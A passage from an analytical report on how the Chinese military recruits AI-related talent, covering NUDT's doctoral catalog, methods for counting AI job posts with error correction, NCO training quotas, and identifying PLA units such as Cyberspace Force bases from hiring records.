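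AI was marginal in this notice. The college was hiring in 12 fields, and only systems science included anything close to AI, under the heading "big data and intelligent systems". The college covers mathematics, physics and weapons science, among other subjects, so its notice is a better guide to NUDT's hiring routes than to its demand for AI researchers.

NUDT fills most of its publicly advertised civilian jobs through the PLA-wide recruitment round. The CMC's Political Work Department excluded serving members of the military from the 2026 round and, in principle, existing civilian personnel. The applicants will therefore not normally include NUDT staff who finish a doctorate and move to an AI team.

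### AI in the doctoral catalog

NUDT planned to admit 764 doctoral students without military status in 2026. Its admissions catalog listed their research options by supervisor, in far more detail than any of its job notices. In the College of Computer Science, 41 of the 57 supervisors in the computer science discipline offered AI as a topic, counting "quantum AI". For 28 of the 41, AI was listed second, after a subject such as computer architecture or distributed computing. Some of these supervisors probably build chips or systems for AI rather than develop new models. One supervisor offered brain-inspired computing and the use of large AI models to help design chips.

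AI is also common under other disciplines. The College of Electronic Science offered automatic target recognition under communications engineering. Under control engineering, the College of Intelligence Science offered swarm intelligence, self-driving vehicles and deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. That college planned to admit 102 civilian doctoral students across all its disciplines, but computer science was not among them, so a search of the catalog for "computer science" would miss the college.

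The discipline closest to the PLA's intelligentization policy is *junshi zhineng*, or "military AI". Translation software may render the term as "military intelligence", which makes it look like a course in spying. Four colleges offer it, with 26 supervisors between them:

| College | Supervisors in military AI | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Science | 15 | Uncrewed combat, precision strike, testing of drone swarms |
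| Electronic Science | 9 | Intelligent sensing and information warfare |
| Computer Science | 1 | Intelligence analysis and battlefield awareness |
| Systems Engineering | 1 | Decision-making, "algorithmic warfare", command and control |

These colleges reserved the discipline for serving personnel, military students and civilian personnel already in the PLA, and planned to admit no civilian students. NUDT publishes the quotas for military students only on the PLA's internal network, so an outsider can see who teaches military AI and what they study, but not how many people they train.

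The brochure offers doctoral places, not jobs, so it is evidence of what NUDT's researchers can supervise rather than whom NUDT wants to hire. Many of the 764 civilian students may leave for companies or other universities, and military graduates may go to units anywhere in the PLA. Still, the catalog rules out the possibility that NUDT advertised no AI posts in the officer plan because it does little AI research.

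### How NUDT can grow without advertising

If the College of Intelligence Science decided to add ten researchers on drone swarms, it could fill all ten positions through the PLA's internal assignments and postdoctoral contracts for its own civilian graduates, without adding a row to the public officer plan.

NUDT also recruits future officers as students. The 2026 brochure has a separate "join the army" column for people who meet the conditions for direct-selection officers and enter the military to study for a doctorate. It lists 50 places in addition to the 764 civilian ones, compared with 11 posts in the officer plan. The colleges of Computer Science and Intelligence Science have eight places each, so Intelligence Science was recruiting prospective officers through admissions even though it looks inactive in the officer plan.

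AMS's software-testing team sought officer-students in 2024, and AMS plans to use this route again for 2027. *精英之路* (2026), a guide for students at Nanchang University, reproduces the 2027 notice, which provisionally lists computer science, weapons science, biology, basic medicine and pharmacy, but no AI discipline.

The National Defense University (国防大学) said in 2025 that it could, when needed, hire new graduates of military universities who lacked military status. A civilian with a doctorate from NUDT could therefore fill a publicly advertised officer post at the National Defense University, even though the PLA had trained them.

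These routes make growth at NUDT hard to rule out, but they are not evidence of it. A better test would be to compare several years of doctoral brochures to see whether the number of military AI supervisors rises or new topics appear. Even this could mislead if existing staff relabel their work to match official priorities.

### Teaching posts and research posts

Five of the 11 officer posts are for research alone, and six combine research with teaching. Four of the six posts that accept computer science are research-only, with two in the College of Computer Science and two at the Xi'an test and training base. The other two are lectureships in electronic countermeasures.

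A university needs computing lecturers whether or not it is expanding in AI, since more students, a new course or a retirement can each create a vacancy. The electronic countermeasures lecturers might teach cadets networks and programming but do research on something else. Their posts are therefore weak evidence of demand for AI research, but they don't rule it out, because the lecturers will be expected to do research as well as teach.

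A research-only post is better evidence that NUDT wants more research capacity, but it does not show what the research is about. The posts in Xi'an are the most suggestive, because a test and training base recruiting people in computing and control engineering may be evaluating autonomous systems. It could just as easily be hiring them to run ranges, process data or build simulations. NUDT described the work at the base only as "research", so an analyst can safely report only that there were two research vacancies open to computer scientists.

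## How can many notices be turned into a measure of demand for AI skills?

An analyst can read NUDT's 11 officer posts in a few minutes, but the PLA has advertised more than 27,000 civilian posts in a single round. To measure demand on that scale, analysts archive the lists, remove reposts, count the posts, decide which ones involve AI, check those decisions by hand and compare years. A mistake at any step affects the final figure, and several common mistakes look like growth in AI hiring.

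### Archiving the lists

Collecting the national list has recently become harder. In its guide for the 2026 intake, the CMC's Political Work Department advised applicants to download the whole post plan before registering. In its announcement for the 2027 intake, it instead sent them to a search system, where they can see a post's requirements and the number of people wanted only after registering and passing a real-name identity check.

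A foreign researcher can't honestly pass that check, so the 2026 plan may be the last full list that outsiders can collect directly. After that, they will depend on copies that employers send to universities or that exam-preparation companies republish, which probably cover the PLA unevenly. If a count falls between the 2026 and 2027 intakes, lost access is the first explanation to rule out.

For each list, and for each later batch of exam-exempt posts, the archive should hold the original file, its web address and the date of collection.

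### Counting each post once

The same notice often appears in several places. A Shanghai government website, for example, hosts a copy of the 2024 job table from the PLA Culture and Arts Center (解放军文化艺术中心). *China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues, 2022), a study of commercial job boards, found duplicates by comparing web addresses and kept the longest version of each posting. Comparing addresses works within one website, but copies of a PLA notice are usually on different sites.

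A post code is a better key for identifying duplicates. NUDT (国防科技大学) numbers every row of its officer plan, starting with QDK20260001, and the national list also has codes. Where a copy has no code, an analyst can match the employer, title, duties, disciplines and location. Similar rows within one official list should be counted separately, because an employer may want two people for nearly identical jobs.

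Analysts should count the number of people wanted. The AMS software-testing team's table has four job titles but nine openings, so counting rows would miss more than half of its demand. If a notice leaves the number to the official plan, as the arts center's does, the analyst should record the number as missing until the plan is available. Analysts should also leave brochure totals out of the sum to avoid double counting. The roughly 130 people that the CMC Audit Office (中央军委审计署) planned to hire, for example, should already appear, post by post, in the national list.

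### Deciding which posts involve AI

The count can depend more on how an AI job is defined than on anything else. Gehlhaus and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classified 6.8 million Chinese job postings and put 31% of them in occupations that could support AI work, including sales and product management. Technical occupations alone made up 14%. *Assessing China's AI Workforce* (Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise, 2023), a follow-up study of the same data, kept only technical postings that contained an AI keyword, and the share fell below 1%.

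For PLA posts, it helps to record separately whether the duties include an AI task, whether the notice names AI or intelligence science as a discipline, and whether it accepts an enabling field such as computer science. The first two give the narrow count, and adding the third gives the broad count. Anyone who disagrees with the definition can then recount without rereading every post.

Each discipline should also be recorded with the degree level it applies to. Under the 2026 rules, someone with a master's degree can apply for a post that requires a bachelor's degree, but only if their bachelor's subject is on the list. Some employers list different subjects for each level, so a post may be open to AI graduates at one level and closed to them at the other.

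Keyword searches produce false matches that are easy to miss in translation. CSET's list included 人机 (*renji*), for "human-machine", and 无人 (*wuren*), for "unmanned". Chinese has no spaces between words, and both strings occur inside 无人机 (*wurenji*), the ordinary word for a drone. A plain text search would therefore match a notice for a drone mechanic to both terms, wrongly counting the job as work on human-machine interaction. This error matters more in military notices than in civilian ones, because the PLA has many drone jobs that involve no AI.

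A trained classifier can use the whole text of a notice instead of single words. CSET's partner, the British company AMPLYFI, trained a language model on about 4,800 hand-labeled postings. More recently, *AI时代的中国劳动力市场*, a report on China's labor market in the age of AI, used a large language model to group job tasks drawn from 743 million recruitment records. Newer models save labor, but researchers still have to measure how often they are wrong.

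### Correcting the count for errors

Two error rates are needed. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are AI posts. Recall is the share of all the real AI posts that the classifier flagged. Multiplying the flagged posts by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the posts that the classifier missed:

true posts ≈ flagged posts × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a classifier flags 200 posts as AI posts, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8. Then 120 of the 200 are in fact AI posts. Those 120 are 80% of all the AI posts, so the total is about 150. The classifier has wrongly flagged 80 posts and missed about 30.

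The corrected figure can be no more reliable than the hand-coded sample behind it. If an analyst checks 50 of the 200 flagged posts and finds 30 correct, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.72. Even with recall known exactly, the total could be from about 115 to 180, so a rise from 150 to 170 the following year would be weak evidence that demand had grown.

Recall is harder to measure because the missed posts are among thousands of irrelevant ones. If the list in this example had 25,000 posts, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain about one of the 30 that the classifier missed. It is more efficient to sample heavily from fields where AI work is likely, such as control engineering and aerospace, and lightly from nursing or accounting, then weight each group by its real size. AMPLYFI and CSET similarly mixed random and targeted samples when they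 labeled postings.

CSET's team favored precision over recall, accepting that it would miss some technical jobs in order to keep out non-technical ones. That choice suits a search for good examples, but a total will be too low unless it is corrected for the missed jobs.

When a notice describes a post only as "research", two careful coders may both be guessing, so their agreement proves little, and a larger sample does not fix this. Gehlhaus and colleagues found that their classifier made the most errors in the job categories where human coders disagreed most. Coders of PLA posts need a "cannot tell" option, and the analyst should report two totals, one that excludes all the posts marked that way and one that includes them all.

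### AI share and concentration

A raw count rises whenever the PLA hires more people of every kind. The AI share corrects for this by dividing AI posts by all posts in the same list. To see whether one unit is unusually focused on AI, an analyst can divide the unit's AI share by the share for the whole force:

concentration = (unit's AI posts ÷ unit's posts) ÷ (all AI posts ÷ all posts)

Suppose 500 of the PLA's 25,000 posts involve AI, which is 2%. A unit with 12 AI posts out of 80 has a share of 15% and a concentration of 7.5, meaning AI is 7.5 times as common in its hiring as in the PLA's as a whole. A unit with one AI post out of two would score 25 because of a single vacancy. Pooling several years and setting a minimum number of posts prevents tiny units from topping the ranking.

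Error rates also vary between units. The audit office would rank high in a broad count because it accepts computing graduates, although they mostly carry out audits. Adjusting that office's count by the precision of the whole list would leave most of the error in place. An analyst should read every flagged post from the top units before publishing a ranking.

### How labels and calendars create false growth

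Chinese employers write discipline requirements using official catalogs, which change over time. The 2022 catalog for postgraduate study made intelligence science (code 1405) a separate discipline from computer science (0812). Employers could then add the new code to jobs that had not changed. In its 2026 hiring plan, the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants listed code 1405 among seven fields it would accept for one post in its information technology department. A narrow count would record that post as an AI job, although the duties were probably ordinary IT support.

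Employers don't all switch catalogs at once. In a 2026 hiring notice, the National Immigration Administration referred applicants to three: a general one from 2018, the postgraduate one from 2022 and an undergraduate one from 2025. The Ministry of Education then revised the undergraduate catalog again in April 2026. Li (2026) reported in *AI-related hiring rises as roles expand* that the revision created an "interdisciplinary studies" category from 11 existing majors, including future robotics, and four new ones, including embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot). A count by category could therefore show new interdisciplinary hiring even if employers wanted the same robotics graduates as before.

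The supply of graduates has a similar effect. Peterson and colleagues noted that the ministry approved 345 universities to offer a new undergraduate AI major between 2019 and 2021, and that the total had reached 440 by 2022. The first students would have graduated in about 2023. Before then, an employer who wanted a new graduate with AI skills had to ask for a degree in computer science or automation.

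Comparing the two counts is a good way to detect relabeling. Suppose 100 posts accept computer science in both years, and in the second year 40 of them also accept intelligence science. The narrow count rises from zero to 40 while the broad count stays at 100, which suggests relabeling. An increase is stronger evidence of growing demand if the number of posts with AI duties also rises.

Another safeguard is to fix the list of search terms at the start of the series and report separately any posts that only newer terms would catch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) did something similar with 14 million vacancies from Chinese listed companies. They compared each job's skills with occupational standards from 2018, so they could identify skills that entered the standards only in 2022.

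Because the annual recruitment round moved to autumn, a count by calendar year can double without any change in hiring. Four rounds opened between January 2023, when the PLA issued its guide for that year's intake, and November 2025, so at least one calendar year contains two lists. Analysts should compare intakes instead. They should also look for posts that the same employer readvertises in the same wording, since the PLA may have failed to fill them the first time, and readvertising an unfilled post does not add demand.

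### The 2021 study of Chinese job boards

The CSET study by Peterson and colleagues is a useful example of the method because it includes a search for military employers. The researchers used postings live on four commercial job boards between April and July 2021. They selected 58,229 jobs from about 955,000 technical ones by looking for at least one of 28 AI terms in the title or description.

Companies in three coastal regions, around Shanghai, Guangzhou and Beijing, accounted for 78% of the postings, and ten cities accounted for 71%. Hunan, where NUDT has its main campus, had 973 postings, less than 2% of the total.

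To find defense employers, the researchers searched for the PLA and for 13 universities that the US government had placed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. Nine of the universities had advertised 79 AI jobs, and the PLA had directly advertised two. These 81 jobs were about 0.14% of the AI postings.

The search for employers was error-prone. Some universities' short names are also common Chinese phrases, and the researchers discarded 117 postings from private companies. If those 117 came from the same search as the 81 they kept, its precision was only about 41% before the manual check.

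Both directly advertised PLA jobs were at the 60th Research Institute in Nanjing, which makes drones and training simulators. One was for an engineer to write image-processing software that detects and tracks objects, and the other was for an aircraft structural designer who would help test drones. The designer's notice contained an AI keyword, but the job seems to have involved little AI, so the PLA's direct total could fairly be counted as one instead of two.

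### Why a defense-affiliated university may not be part of the PLA

Most of the 79 university jobs were also only indirectly connected to the armed forces. Seven of the 13 universities, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, report to China's industry ministry. They do a lot of military research, but their employees are not PLA personnel. Only six of the jobs were at a main campus. Most of the others were at institutes that universities had set up elsewhere, often with local governments that wanted to attract technology firms.

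Beihang University in Beijing had the most openings, 30 of the 79, but none of its openings were in Beijing. Fourteen were at an institute in Kunming, half of them in a center for unmanned systems. Some of that work may well reach the military. Others among the 79 were teaching jobs, including some at a college of Sichuan University about 37 miles from its main campus.

NUDT is the exception, because it belongs to the PLA. It had three of the 79 openings, all for algorithm engineers at its College of Electronic Science in Changsha. By this standard, the study found five PLA postings, three from NUDT and two from the Nanjing institute. Counting all 81 as PLA demand would overstate it by about 16 times.

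### Why commercial job boards miss most military hiring

These boards can leave out many posts. The 2021 civilian-personnel round had 27,821 posts, and its registration week fell in April, within the period CSET studied. But a post would have appeared in the dataset only if the employer had also paid to advertise it on one of the boards.

PLA employers have little reason to advertise on commercial job boards, because civilian applicants have to register on the Military Talent Network anyway. The jobs left for commercial boards are mainly for contract staff, and the Nanjing institute may have been advertising jobs of this kind. Peterson and colleagues also thought their low count meant that the PLA recruits mostly through other channels.

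About 95% of the postings in the sample came from one website, 51Job, partly because other sites blocked automated collection. Most were for junior staff, since employers often find senior people through personal contacts. The dates are also imprecise, because some of the postings that were live in 2021 had been online since 2016. The dataset shows what was on display in 2021, whereas a PLA list shows the openings in one recruitment round.

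The results are best treated as historical, because the researchers collected the data more than a year before ChatGPT's release and their keyword list has no term for large language models. By early 2026, according to Li, these models were the AI skill that employers most often wanted from Chinese graduates.

### Comparing the PLA with the civilian market

Growth in PLA demand for AI skills means little without a civilian comparison, because AI hiring has risen across China. China Daily's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles* (2026) reports that AI jobs made up 26.23% of "new economy" postings on the recruitment platform Maimai in the first two months of 2026, up from 2.29% a year earlier. The "new economy" here means industries built on technologies such as the internet, cloud computing and AI.

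Other Maimai figures show much slower growth:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI jobs among new-economy postings, January–February | 2.29% | 26.23% | 11.5 times |
| New postings that explicitly require AI or large-model skills | 22.35% | 34.39% | 1.5 times |
| AI-related share of new graduate postings (January–May in 2026) | 26.41% | 37.56% | 1.4 times |

In 2025, more than a fifth of postings already required AI skills, but Maimai counted only about one in 44 as an AI job. These figures are hard to reconcile unless "AI job" was a narrow label that year. The elevenfold jump most likely occurred because employers began to describe existing kinds of work as AI jobs, or because Maimai widened its category. Real demand grew too, but probably at a rate closer to the other two measures.

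The graduate figure is the best match for the PLA, which also recruits many people straight from university. Comparing growth rates is still safer than comparing levels, because Maimai looks at skills in job descriptions, while most PLA rows list only disciplines. The PLA's total also includes nurses, archivists and musicians, so the comparison should be limited to engineering and research posts.

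Suppose the AI share of those posts rose from 10% to 15% in a year. The PLA would only have kept pace with civilian employers, so the increase alone would not show a strong shift in military priorities. A rise to 30% would be harder to explain by the general market, if it remained after the checks for relabeling.

Pay elsewhere can also affect how often the PLA has to advertise. Maimai put average pay for new AI jobs at 60,738 yuan a month, about four times what the audit office said a new civilian employee with a doctorate takes home in Beijing. The Maimai figure presumably includes experienced staff and pay before tax, so the real gap is smaller. Even so, the PLA may have to advertise some AI posts repeatedly, and fill rates are needed to distinguish repeat notices from growth in the number of posts.

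### What vacancy data show about companies

Economists have used the same method on companies' job postings for years. *Complement or substitute?* (2024) covers almost 10 million US postings from 2018 to 2024 and counts a job as an AI role if it lists at least one AI skill. This works reasonably well where employers describe jobs in detail, but it would not work for NUDT's officer plan, which barely describes them.

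Researchers can also use company data to check whether hiring goes together with other changes. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) summarizes a study by Jensen and Schneider, which found that companies seeking a larger share of digital skills were more productive, especially when those skills were in data science and AI, and that their total employment later grew. Chen and colleagues found that AI adoption led listed Chinese companies to ask for a wider range of skills, including some that official standards had not yet recognized.

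But a higher AI share does not always mean a larger workforce. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research by Acemoglu and Restrepo on US job postings from 2010 to 2018, which found that companies more exposed to AI hired more AI staff but fewer people overall. Their AI share would have risen partly because other hiring shrank. The same could happen in the PLA if it cut office or hospital posts, so analysts should always publish the number of AI posts beside the share.

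The PLA is harder to study this way because it does not publish productivity or staffing figures by unit. It also fills approved positions, while a company can create a job when it sees a use for one. A rising share of PLA notices that mention AI is therefore good evidence that PLA employers are seeking people with different skills, but much weaker evidence that they are using more AI.

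## Which AI-related skills does the PLA seek across its services?

The PLA's public recruitment plans include many more places for technicians than for AI researchers. In 2026, seven of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions offered a total of 6,601 places for targeted-training NCOs, who learn a trade at a civilian college before they enlist. The 2022 national list of civilian posts had only 1,444 in scientific research, across all subjects. The years differ, and some of the NCOs will go to the People's Armed Police, but neither is likely to explain such a large gap.

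"AI talent" can refer to several kinds of work, and the PLA tends to recruit for them through different channels:

| Work | Usual channels | Usual education |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or testing AI | Research posts for officers and civilian personnel; postgraduate study in the military | Master's degree or doctorate |
| Building software, networks and data systems | Technical posts for officers and civilian personnel; academy graduates | Bachelor's degree or higher |
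| Operating and maintaining drones and automated equipment | Targeted-training NCOs; conscripts; civilian skills personnel | Three-year college diploma or less |

The boundaries are loose. The AMS software-testing team, for example, wanted AI engineers but required only a bachelor's degree. Still, *湖南省2026年军队院校招生政策答疑* (2026), an interview with a conscription official in the Hunan newspaper 潇湘晨报, describes a similar division. Academy graduates mostly go into command, management or technical research and development, while targeted-training NCOs go straight into technical posts.

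### People who develop AI

Most of the public evidence about AI developers comes from NUDT and AMS, and even these two often recruit developers under the name of another field. For example, according to the notice in *精英之路*, AMS left AI off its provisional list of fields for the 2027 officer-students but also invited graduates in supporting majors to apply, so an AI graduate could probably apply under computer science.

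Other employers leave only occasional traces, such as the Nanjing drone institute's advertisement in 2021 for an engineer to write object-tracking software.

The academies' enrollment plan could show which technical majors the PLA is expanding. 中国军网 published the 2026 plan in June as more than 20 images, so its text can't be searched by keyword. An analyst would have to extract the tables with text-recognition software and check the results by eye. Students admitted under the plan will not graduate until about 2030.

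### People who build software, networks and data systems

For this work, PLA employers usually ask for computing degrees. Three recent recruitment notices from NUDT (国防科技大学), AMS and the CMC Audit Office (中央军委审计署) show the typical wording.

| Call | Size | Computing | AI, data, unmanned systems or simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT officers, 2026–2027 | 11 posts | Accepted for six posts | None named |
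| AMS officer-students, 2027 | No total | One of five fields | None named |
| Audit Office civilian personnel, 2026 | About 130 posts | Among the main fields | Big data |

Only the Audit Office names data, and its recruits will mostly carry out audits.

This small convenience sample cannot be used to estimate a percentage for the whole PLA. All three employers report directly to the CMC, so the sample contains no posts from the services or the newer arms. A better sample would take random rows from each service's part of the national civilian list. Anyone who saved the full 2026 file could do this, but the identity check prevents outsiders from doing so for 2027.

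### The 2025 plan for technical NCOs

*The Technical Backbone*, from the US Department of the Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), draws much larger conclusions from a single recruitment plan. CASI analyzed the 2025 quotas for targeted-training NCOs.

CASI argues that the PLA is turning its NCO corps, once mainly senior enlisted leaders who linked officers and soldiers, into a corps of technical specialists. Recruiting from civilian colleges lets the PLA expand that corps without training as many junior soldiers itself.

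CASI also interprets the quotas as a sign of how each service is modernizing. In its view, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force are developing along different paths that complement one another in joint operations. The 2025 plan was the first with quotas for the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force. CASI infers that these three arms will support the rest of the PLA and experiment with new ways of using forces. It concludes that the plan partly shows how the PLA is allocating people for "future intelligent and multi-domain warfare".

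The claim about technical specialists is well supported, because the program exists to produce them. Support for the claim about intelligent warfare depends on what the recruits will learn and which jobs they will do.

### What the technicians learn

*36所高职院校在甘肃招收定向培养军士730人* (苏, 2026) describes the program as training for jobs that are technically complex, take a long time to learn and exist in both military and civilian life. The colleges build the armed forces' stated needs into their teaching. The overlap with civilian work probably favors trades that colleges already teach, such as engine repair or network maintenance.

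Students spend two and a half years at college and six months with the force that recruited them. 孙 (2026) explains in *今年定向培养军士在黑龙江计划招收230人* that each college designs its courses with a teaching body chosen by the recruiting force's political department. The specialist courses emphasize basic theory and operating skills. Graduates must reach at least the intermediate grade for skilled workers, which is below "senior worker" and "technician".

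This training prepares someone to launch a drone, replace its parts or keep a radio network running, but not to design the drone's navigation software.

Entry standards are consistent with this. Shandong required a score of at least 240 out of 750 on the college entrance exam, though successful applicants may score much higher (徐, 2026, *47所高校面向山东招定向培养军士 普通类提前批报考*). Jiangxi's conscription office promised a medical examination to every applicant above the cutoff for bachelor's programs, so it evidently expected some applicants who could have gone to university (*江西省2026年招收定向培养军士工作全面开启*, 2026).

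The timetable gives CASI's argument some support. A student who enrolled in 2025 should enlist in March 2028, receive NCO rank that September and serve until at least 2033. The 2025 quotas therefore reflect what the PLA expected to need several years later. But a three-year course is a slow way to meet a need for machine-learning skills, because the tools change quickly. It better suits trades in which the PLA can predict demand.

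### The 2026 plan, province by province

Applicants see the NCO plan one province at a time, and the specialties are often in a separate document. *全国36所地方高校拟在湘招收定向培养军士1762人* (舒, 2026) presents the details for Hunan as nine images. *714人！2026年安徽省定向培养军士院校报考须知* (凤凰网, 2026) directs applicants to Anhui's admissions guide. *6月25日至7月1日报名！2026年宁夏招收定向培养军士通告发布* (宁夏网络广播电视台, 2026) directs Ningxia applicants to the conscription office's social media account.

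The totals are easier to collect:

| Province or region | Places | Places for women | Colleges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 1,886 | 9 | 47 | 徐 |
| Hunan | 1,762 | 2 | 36 | 舒 |
| Jiangxi | 972 | 2 | 35 | Jiangxi's conscription office |
| Gansu | 730 | 2 | 36 | 苏 |
| Anhui | 714 | 2 | 43 | 凤凰网 |
| Ningxia | 307 | 2 | 16 | 宁夏网络广播电视台 |
| Heilongjiang | 230 | 2 | not given | 孙 |

These figures combine the PLA and the People's Armed Police and do not divide the places by service. They also cannot be scaled up to a national total, because the provinces vary too much. Gansu, for example, has fewer people than Heilongjiang but more than three times as many places.

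Only 21 of the 6,601 places were for women, and NUDT restricted ten of its 11 officer posts to men. If a shortage of computing skills were the PLA's main concern, it could easily widen the pool of applicants by opening more of these places to women.

Jiangxi's conscription office named all 35 colleges that were recruiting there. Their names give a rough idea of the industries they serve:

| Industry in the college's name | Colleges |
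|---|---|
| Transport and vehicles | 8 |
| Aviation and space | 6 |
| Information | 4 |
| Ships and maritime work | 3 |
| Construction, water and power, defense industry, natural resources, or sport | 5 |
| No particular industry | 9 |

Colleges for vehicles, aircraft and ships outnumber information colleges by 17 to four. The names are only a rough guide to what the colleges teach, since a transport college may teach drone repair and an information college may train radio operators. But the list looks like a plan to staff a large mechanized force, with computing as one need among several.

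Shandong's rules also restrict certain majors to applicants who pass the medical standard for surface ships, and others to those who meet the standard for special forces. These requirements show where the recruits will serve, but not whether their work will involve AI.

### Is the PLA preparing for intelligent warfare?

The plan is compatible with CASI's conclusion, but it would probably look much the same if the PLA were only trying to maintain modern equipment. AI-guided and manually steered drones both need people to charge their batteries and replace their rotors. If a college received a quota of 40 students in drone technology, that would be good evidence that the PLA expects to have more drones to operate or repair. The quota would not show whether those drones will choose their own routes or targets, because it does not specify the equipment.

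The program's 2012 pilot also came eight years before the Party leadership's push for intelligentization, and some of the specialties are certainly older. The Army had a school for communications NCOs before the Information Support Force existed, so quotas for communications technicians may continue older training under that new force.

The same applies to the separate quotas for the three new arms, which did not exist before April 2024 and so had no earlier quotas. To find out whether demand grew, an analyst would have to compare the total of their 2025 quotas with the earlier quotas for the Strategic Support Force, which they replaced. Without that comparison, the new quotas are evidence of a reorganization, not of growing demand. They do show that the new arms want technicians as well as the engineers and hackers people tend to associate with space and cyber forces.

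In March 2026, a military spokesman named intelligentization as a focus of defense spending for the first time, according to *国防支出首提“智能化”* (郭, 2026). A Chinese military expert told the outlet that unmanned equipment for land, sea and air had appeared in realistic exercises, which would create work for operators and mechanics. But the expert also judged that the PLA had largely completed mechanization and made important progress on informatization, while intelligentization had only just begun. If so, most of the technicians recruited in 2025 will probably spend their first years on vehicles, ships, aircraft and networks that the PLA would need even without intelligentization.

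For now, the NCO plan is strong evidence that the PLA wants better technicians but weak evidence about AI. CASI's inference would be much stronger if the share of places for drones, data and networks had risen between the pre-2020 plans and the current ones, at the same colleges and for the same forces. It would also be much stronger if course material taught students to supervise autonomous systems or prepare data for them.

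### How the Navy finds technical staff

Another reason to train technicians at civilian colleges is that the PLA has trouble attracting strong science students in other ways. *Filling the Ranks* (Richter and Arostegui 2026), a report for the China Maritime Studies Institute, found that the Navy seems to recruit enough people but struggles with their quality. Students who do well in science and technology can usually expect well-paid civilian jobs. Recruiting is hardest in cities, where the Navy tends to attract poorer applicants with weaker school records. Richter and Arostegui think the growth of technical training at civilian colleges is probably a response to these problems.

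This explanation fits the modest entry standards better than an AI talent drive does. Both could be true, however, since a fleet with more complex ships needs more technicians, and a navy that can't hire people with the right skills has to train them. The report's main findings emphasize technical skill in general and do not single out AI.

The Navy's channels also limit what an outsider can learn about its needs:

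- Conscription supplies most of its personnel. The state considers recruits' preferences but assigns them by education, fitness and quota.
- Direct-selection officers apply for specific positions, and the naval organization that is hiring reviews their applications. These openings are the most informative about particular skills.
- Five naval academies train officers, and NUDT also recruits school leavers for the Navy.
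- A separate office recruits pilots.

The PLA as a whole has greatly increased the proportion of college-educated recruits. Some conscripts may therefore have studied computing or drone technology. The Navy could assign them to that work without advertising a post, so a count of naval AI vacancies would not include them.

Richter and Arostegui also describe a shift to what the PLA calls precision recruitment, in which local offices screen potential conscripts, NCOs and officers in advance. If this works, the Navy will find more of its technicians by approaching suitable students directly, and public notices will become a less complete record of the skills it wants.

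### Why there is no force-wide count

No published count of AI-related posts covers all the services and recruitment channels. The direct-selection officer plans come from individual services and universities, the national civilian list leaves out skills posts, and the NCO plan lists majors instead of jobs. The services cannot yet be ranked by demand for AI skills, because a high total for one might only mean that it publishes more detail.

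Adding the lists together would also create errors. The same college recruits in many provinces, and all five of the Hunan colleges in the program also appear on Jiangxi's list. Adding a college's national quota to the provincial totals would count the same students twice. The NCO figures also cover people who will start work about three years later, whereas civilian vacancies are for people the PLA wants within months.

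The NCO part of the count would be easiest to complete. According to 孙, officials enter every targeted-training place under a separate category in the Ministry of Education's national admissions system, so the ministry should be able to produce a full table by college and major. Outsiders have to rebuild it from provincial guides, attachments and images.

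## Which military units can be identified from their hiring?

Analysts have used hiring records to help identify PLA units that official sources rarely name, including the regional headquarters of the Cyberspace Force. The records have revealed much less about which of these units work on AI.

### How employers hide their names

Operational units usually disclose less about themselves than the PLA's universities and research academies do. In a 2021 call for officers, the Strategic Support Force (战略支援部队 (2021)) listed disciplines from computer science to geology and told applicants that they would join field units, schools and research institutes, without naming any of them.

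Many job lists identify the employer only as "a certain unit" and a number, which is little help in working out which unit is hiring. In the part of the PLA's 2023 officer plan that covers posts open to graduates in physics and related fields, the Army's "unit 1" offered jobs in Fuzhou, Xiamen, Hangzhou, Nanjing and Sihong, so the label probably covers several units under one command.

A five-digit cover designator is more useful because analysts can look it up in other records, but the PLA seems to be using designators less in public. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in April 2025* (2025), a survey of Chinese military news, found that articles in earlier years identified units by designator but none did in 2025. Recorded Future (2023), a threat-intelligence company, judged that the PLA very likely tries to stop foreigners from collecting military information from Chinese sources.

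The Army still inadvertently reveals some identifying details. According to *China's Army in 2025* (2026), photo captions can link equipment to a particular group army and occasionally show a unit's identifiers.

### From a notice to a unit

An analyst who has a unit's five-digit designator can search for it in construction tenders, patents and research papers, where it sometimes appears beside an address or the unit's true name. Unit 32145, for example, is also known as the 161st Air Assault Brigade. The identification is strong if two independent records from the same period pair the designator with the same name.

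An address is weaker evidence than a unit number, because several units can share a compound and a unit can move. It works best as a check on a match the analyst has already made by number.

A campus recruitment visit shows that a unit was looking for graduates on a certain date. The university may also publish the unit's address, branch locations and a description of its work. But the recruiters may represent a parent organization, and the students they hire may work in another city.

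Research specialties are the weakest evidence of which unit posted a notice. Dozens of PLA units need computer scientists, so two notices seeking them may come from different employers. Even a rare specialty only reduces the number of possible units.

### Costello's map of the Cyberspace Force

The most detailed public example of using recruitment notices to identify PLA units is *The Cyberspace Force* (Costello, 2025), by a former US cyber official. It covers the arm that took over the PLA's cyber units in April 2024. The study combines thousands of recruitment notices with procurement documents, academic research and news reports, and finds that the force has five regional "technical reconnaissance bases". Technical reconnaissance is the PLA's term for gathering intelligence from communications and computer networks.

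Each base covers roughly the same area as one theater command but answers to the Cyberspace Force. The PLA built the bases mainly from bureaus that had belonged to its military regions, its services and the signals intelligence department of the former General Staff.

| Base | Designator | Headquarters | Size | Record cited for the designator | Record cited for the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
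| Eastern | 32046 | Nanjing | About seven offices and a training group | Recruitment page, 2023 | Tender, 2018 |
| Southern | 32053 | Guangzhou | At least ten offices | Recruitment pages, 2018–2024 | Apparent tender, 2017 |
| Western | 32058 | Chengdu | At least eight offices | Web page of unclear type, 2019 | Recruitment page, 2023 |
| Northern | 32065 | Shenyang | At least ten offices | Recruitment page, 2023 | University career site, 2025 |
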